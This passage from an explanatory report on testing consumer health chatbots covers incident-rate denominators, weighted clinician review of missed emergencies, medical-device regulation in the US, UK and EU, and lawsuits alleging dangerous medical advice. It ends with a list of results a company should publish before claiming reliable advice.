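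Users and clinicians can also report incidents. Testers should turn each confirmed report into several cases in the test bank, with different patients and wording, to see whether the fault is general.

### Counting incidents

Incident reports can't give an error rate by themselves. In this invented example, two chatbots receive reports of missed emergencies over the same year.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
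|---|---|---|
| Reports of missed emergencies | 60 | 40 |
| Health conversations | 100 million | 40 million |
| Reports per million health conversations | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Conversations about new symptoms | 1 million | 2 million |
| Reports per million conversations about new symptoms | 60 | 20 |

Chatbot A has more reports of missed emergencies than chatbot B. B has more reports per health conversation, but most of A's health conversations are about recipes and exercise, where there is no emergency to miss. Among comparable conversations, A has three times as many reports as B.

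Companies' usage figures don't provide this denominator. Digital Health Insights reports that Microsoft's Copilot products answer 50 million consumer health questions a day and that 230 million people a week put health questions to ChatGPT. The first figure counts questions and the second counts people, and neither is limited to new symptoms.

Even with the right denominator, A's higher report rate could mean that its users are more willing to report. People choose whether to report, so a news story can double the reports in a week even when the chatbot hasn't changed. A sudden rise is a good reason to review more conversations and measure the error rate.

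### Reviewing a week of conversations

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations about symptoms in a week and advises urgent care in 2,000 of them and less urgent action in the other 98,000. Clinicians review every urgent answer and a random 2,000 of the rest, so each reviewed non-urgent answer represents 49 non-urgent answers.

| Chatbot's advice | Conversations | Reviewed | Urgent, in the reviewers' judgement | Weight | Estimated urgent cases |
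|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 2,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Not urgent | 98,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 49 | 294 |

With the weights, the chatbot caught 900 of an estimated 1,194 urgent cases, a sensitivity of 75%. Without them, its sensitivity would appear to be 99%, because the reviewers found only 906 urgent cases and the chatbot had flagged 900 of those. The weighting is the correction for verification bias used earlier.

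The estimate depends heavily on the six misses. Their 95% interval runs from about 110 to 640 misses in the whole week, which puts sensitivity between 58% and 89%. Reviewing 10,000 non-urgent answers and finding 30 misses would narrow the sensitivity range to between 68% and 82%, but at three minutes per answer it would take clinicians 500 hours. Reviewers can find more misses in the same time by sampling more conversations that mention chest pain, breathlessness or a baby, provided that they give those conversations smaller weights to correct for the oversampling.

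Reviewers' mistakes are also multiplied by 49. A reviewer who wrongly marked one in 200 non-urgent cases as urgent would add about 10 false misses to the sample and 490 to the estimate, more than the chatbot's actual misses. A second clinician should therefore check every apparent miss without knowing the first one's decision.

### What companies disclose

No company seems to have published how often its consumer chatbot misses an emergency in live use. OpenAI publishes usage figures and its models' HealthBench scores, and has commissioned studies of a clinic tool built on its model. The safeguards TechTarget lists for the consumer products are mostly about privacy, such as not selling users' data. Amazon's health assistant also connects people with urgent symptoms to clinicians, which helps only if the assistant recognises the symptoms.

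Outside researchers can test any public chatbot with their own cases, as Ramaswamy's team did, but only the company has its users' conversations. An independent auditor could check live use if the auditor drew a random sample of those conversations, read them on the company's secure system and had the right to publish the results whatever they were. If the company picked the conversations, it could choose ones that made the chatbot look good, and the audit would be weak evidence of how the chatbot usually performs.

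Hospitals do some checks on the tools they buy. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools closely. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening." People who use a chatbot at home have no hospital to check it for them.

### How a stated purpose decides the rules

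Whether the law treats a chatbot as a medical device depends largely on how its maker presents its purpose. The table shows the legal position in late 2026.

| | General chatbot, no medical claims | Software sold to diagnose or treat people | What is changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Outside the FDA's purview | A device, with exceptions | The FDA is weighing comments on generative AI |
| Great Britain | Unlikely to be a device | Likely to be a device | The government has accepted 44 recommendations for reform |
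| EU | Not a device, but the AI Act requires documentation of the underlying model | A device, usually needing outside certification | Stricter AI Act rules for medical devices haven't taken effect yet |

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, explained in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a model is likely to qualify as a medical device if its developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims that people can use it for them.

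Under the MHRA's guidance on software that records consultations, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a program that only summarises a conversation for the clinician to check is not a medical device, but it becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA considers promotional material when deciding a product's purpose, and a general disclaimer doesn't cancel medical claims "made or implied elsewhere". By that reasoning, OpenAI's published story about Lauren Bannon's diagnosis might count as an implied medical claim in Britain. However, the guidance covers a different kind of product, and no regulator seems to have decided the question.

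ChatGPT Health launched in the US with a disclaimer that it was not for diagnosis or treatment, which marked it as a wellness product, according to Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026). In January, Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI was holding the product back from the UK and EU while it worked on compliance.

In the US, makers of wellness products should avoid features that could imply diagnosis, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. Another exception covers some software that helps doctors make decisions, but software for time-critical decisions is still a device, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The FDA revised both sets of guidance in January 2026, but neither specifically mentions AI, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's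 *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device, because people can use it to diagnose symptoms and nothing in its design prevents that. The argument depends on whether foreseeable use should outweigh a disclaimer. If it did, testing would be easier. A company that states which illness, user and decision its chatbot is meant for makes a claim that a study can refute, but also makes regulation more likely, so the present rules give companies a reason to stay vague.

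### Rules still being written

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI. The discussion paper the FDA released in August would sort such software by how far it directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Covington, the FDA would hold the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluating it, even if another company supplies the model. The discussion paper doesn't settle which chatbots count as devices.

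The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit software that changes often, but only if the monitoring happens. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has suggested this exchange before but been reluctant to make it. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

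Britain is further along. An independent commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and be monitored continuously afterwards, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also wants a public register where people can look up incidents involving a particular device. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission was concerned that makers can declare many AI products low-risk themselves and simply register them, and it recommended fines for breaking the rules. The government accepted every recommendation on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it still has to carry them out. The public register would cover only medical devices, so incidents involving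 a general chatbot could remain hidden from the public.

British and EU law both define a medical device as something intended for use on human beings, so an app that claims to diagnose dogs isn't one, however specific its claims. Pet owners depend on ordinary consumer law and on whatever the company chooses to publish.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

In October 2026 at least eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and causes other harms (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

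Individuals have also sued, in one case accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). Another case concerns advice on treatment for a man's mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

These are allegations, and lawyers choose their cases at least as selectively as journalists do. But a court can order a company to hand over the full conversation and the model version that produced it, which testimonials rarely include. The states' cases could also reveal internal test results, because they concern whether OpenAI misled the public. A settlement could end those cases before that evidence comes out.

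### What to publish before claiming reliable advice

A company that claims its chatbot gives reliable health advice should publish the following.

1. The claim itself, with the users, the symptoms or species, the decision and the alternative it would replace.
2. The product, model version, settings and test dates, and whether users still get that version.
3. The source and number of cases, including how many different emergencies and how many people or animals with nothing seriously wrong.
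4. How clinicians settled the right answers, whether they had seen the chatbot's replies, and how often they disagreed.
5. The pass mark, in a plan registered before the test.
6. All the counts in the two-by-two table, with refusals and unclear replies listed separately.
7. What real users decided after using the chatbot, compared with similar people who used the alternative.
8. Separate results for children, older people, each language offered and each species, with intervals.
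9. The error rate in live use, with the number of conversations reviewed, how the reviewers chose them and the weights.
10. Confirmed incidents, the number of comparable conversations, and what the company changed in response.
11. A log of every update, with its retest results and the kinds of case that got worse.
12. Who paid for the tests, who could see the data, and how an outside team can repeat them.
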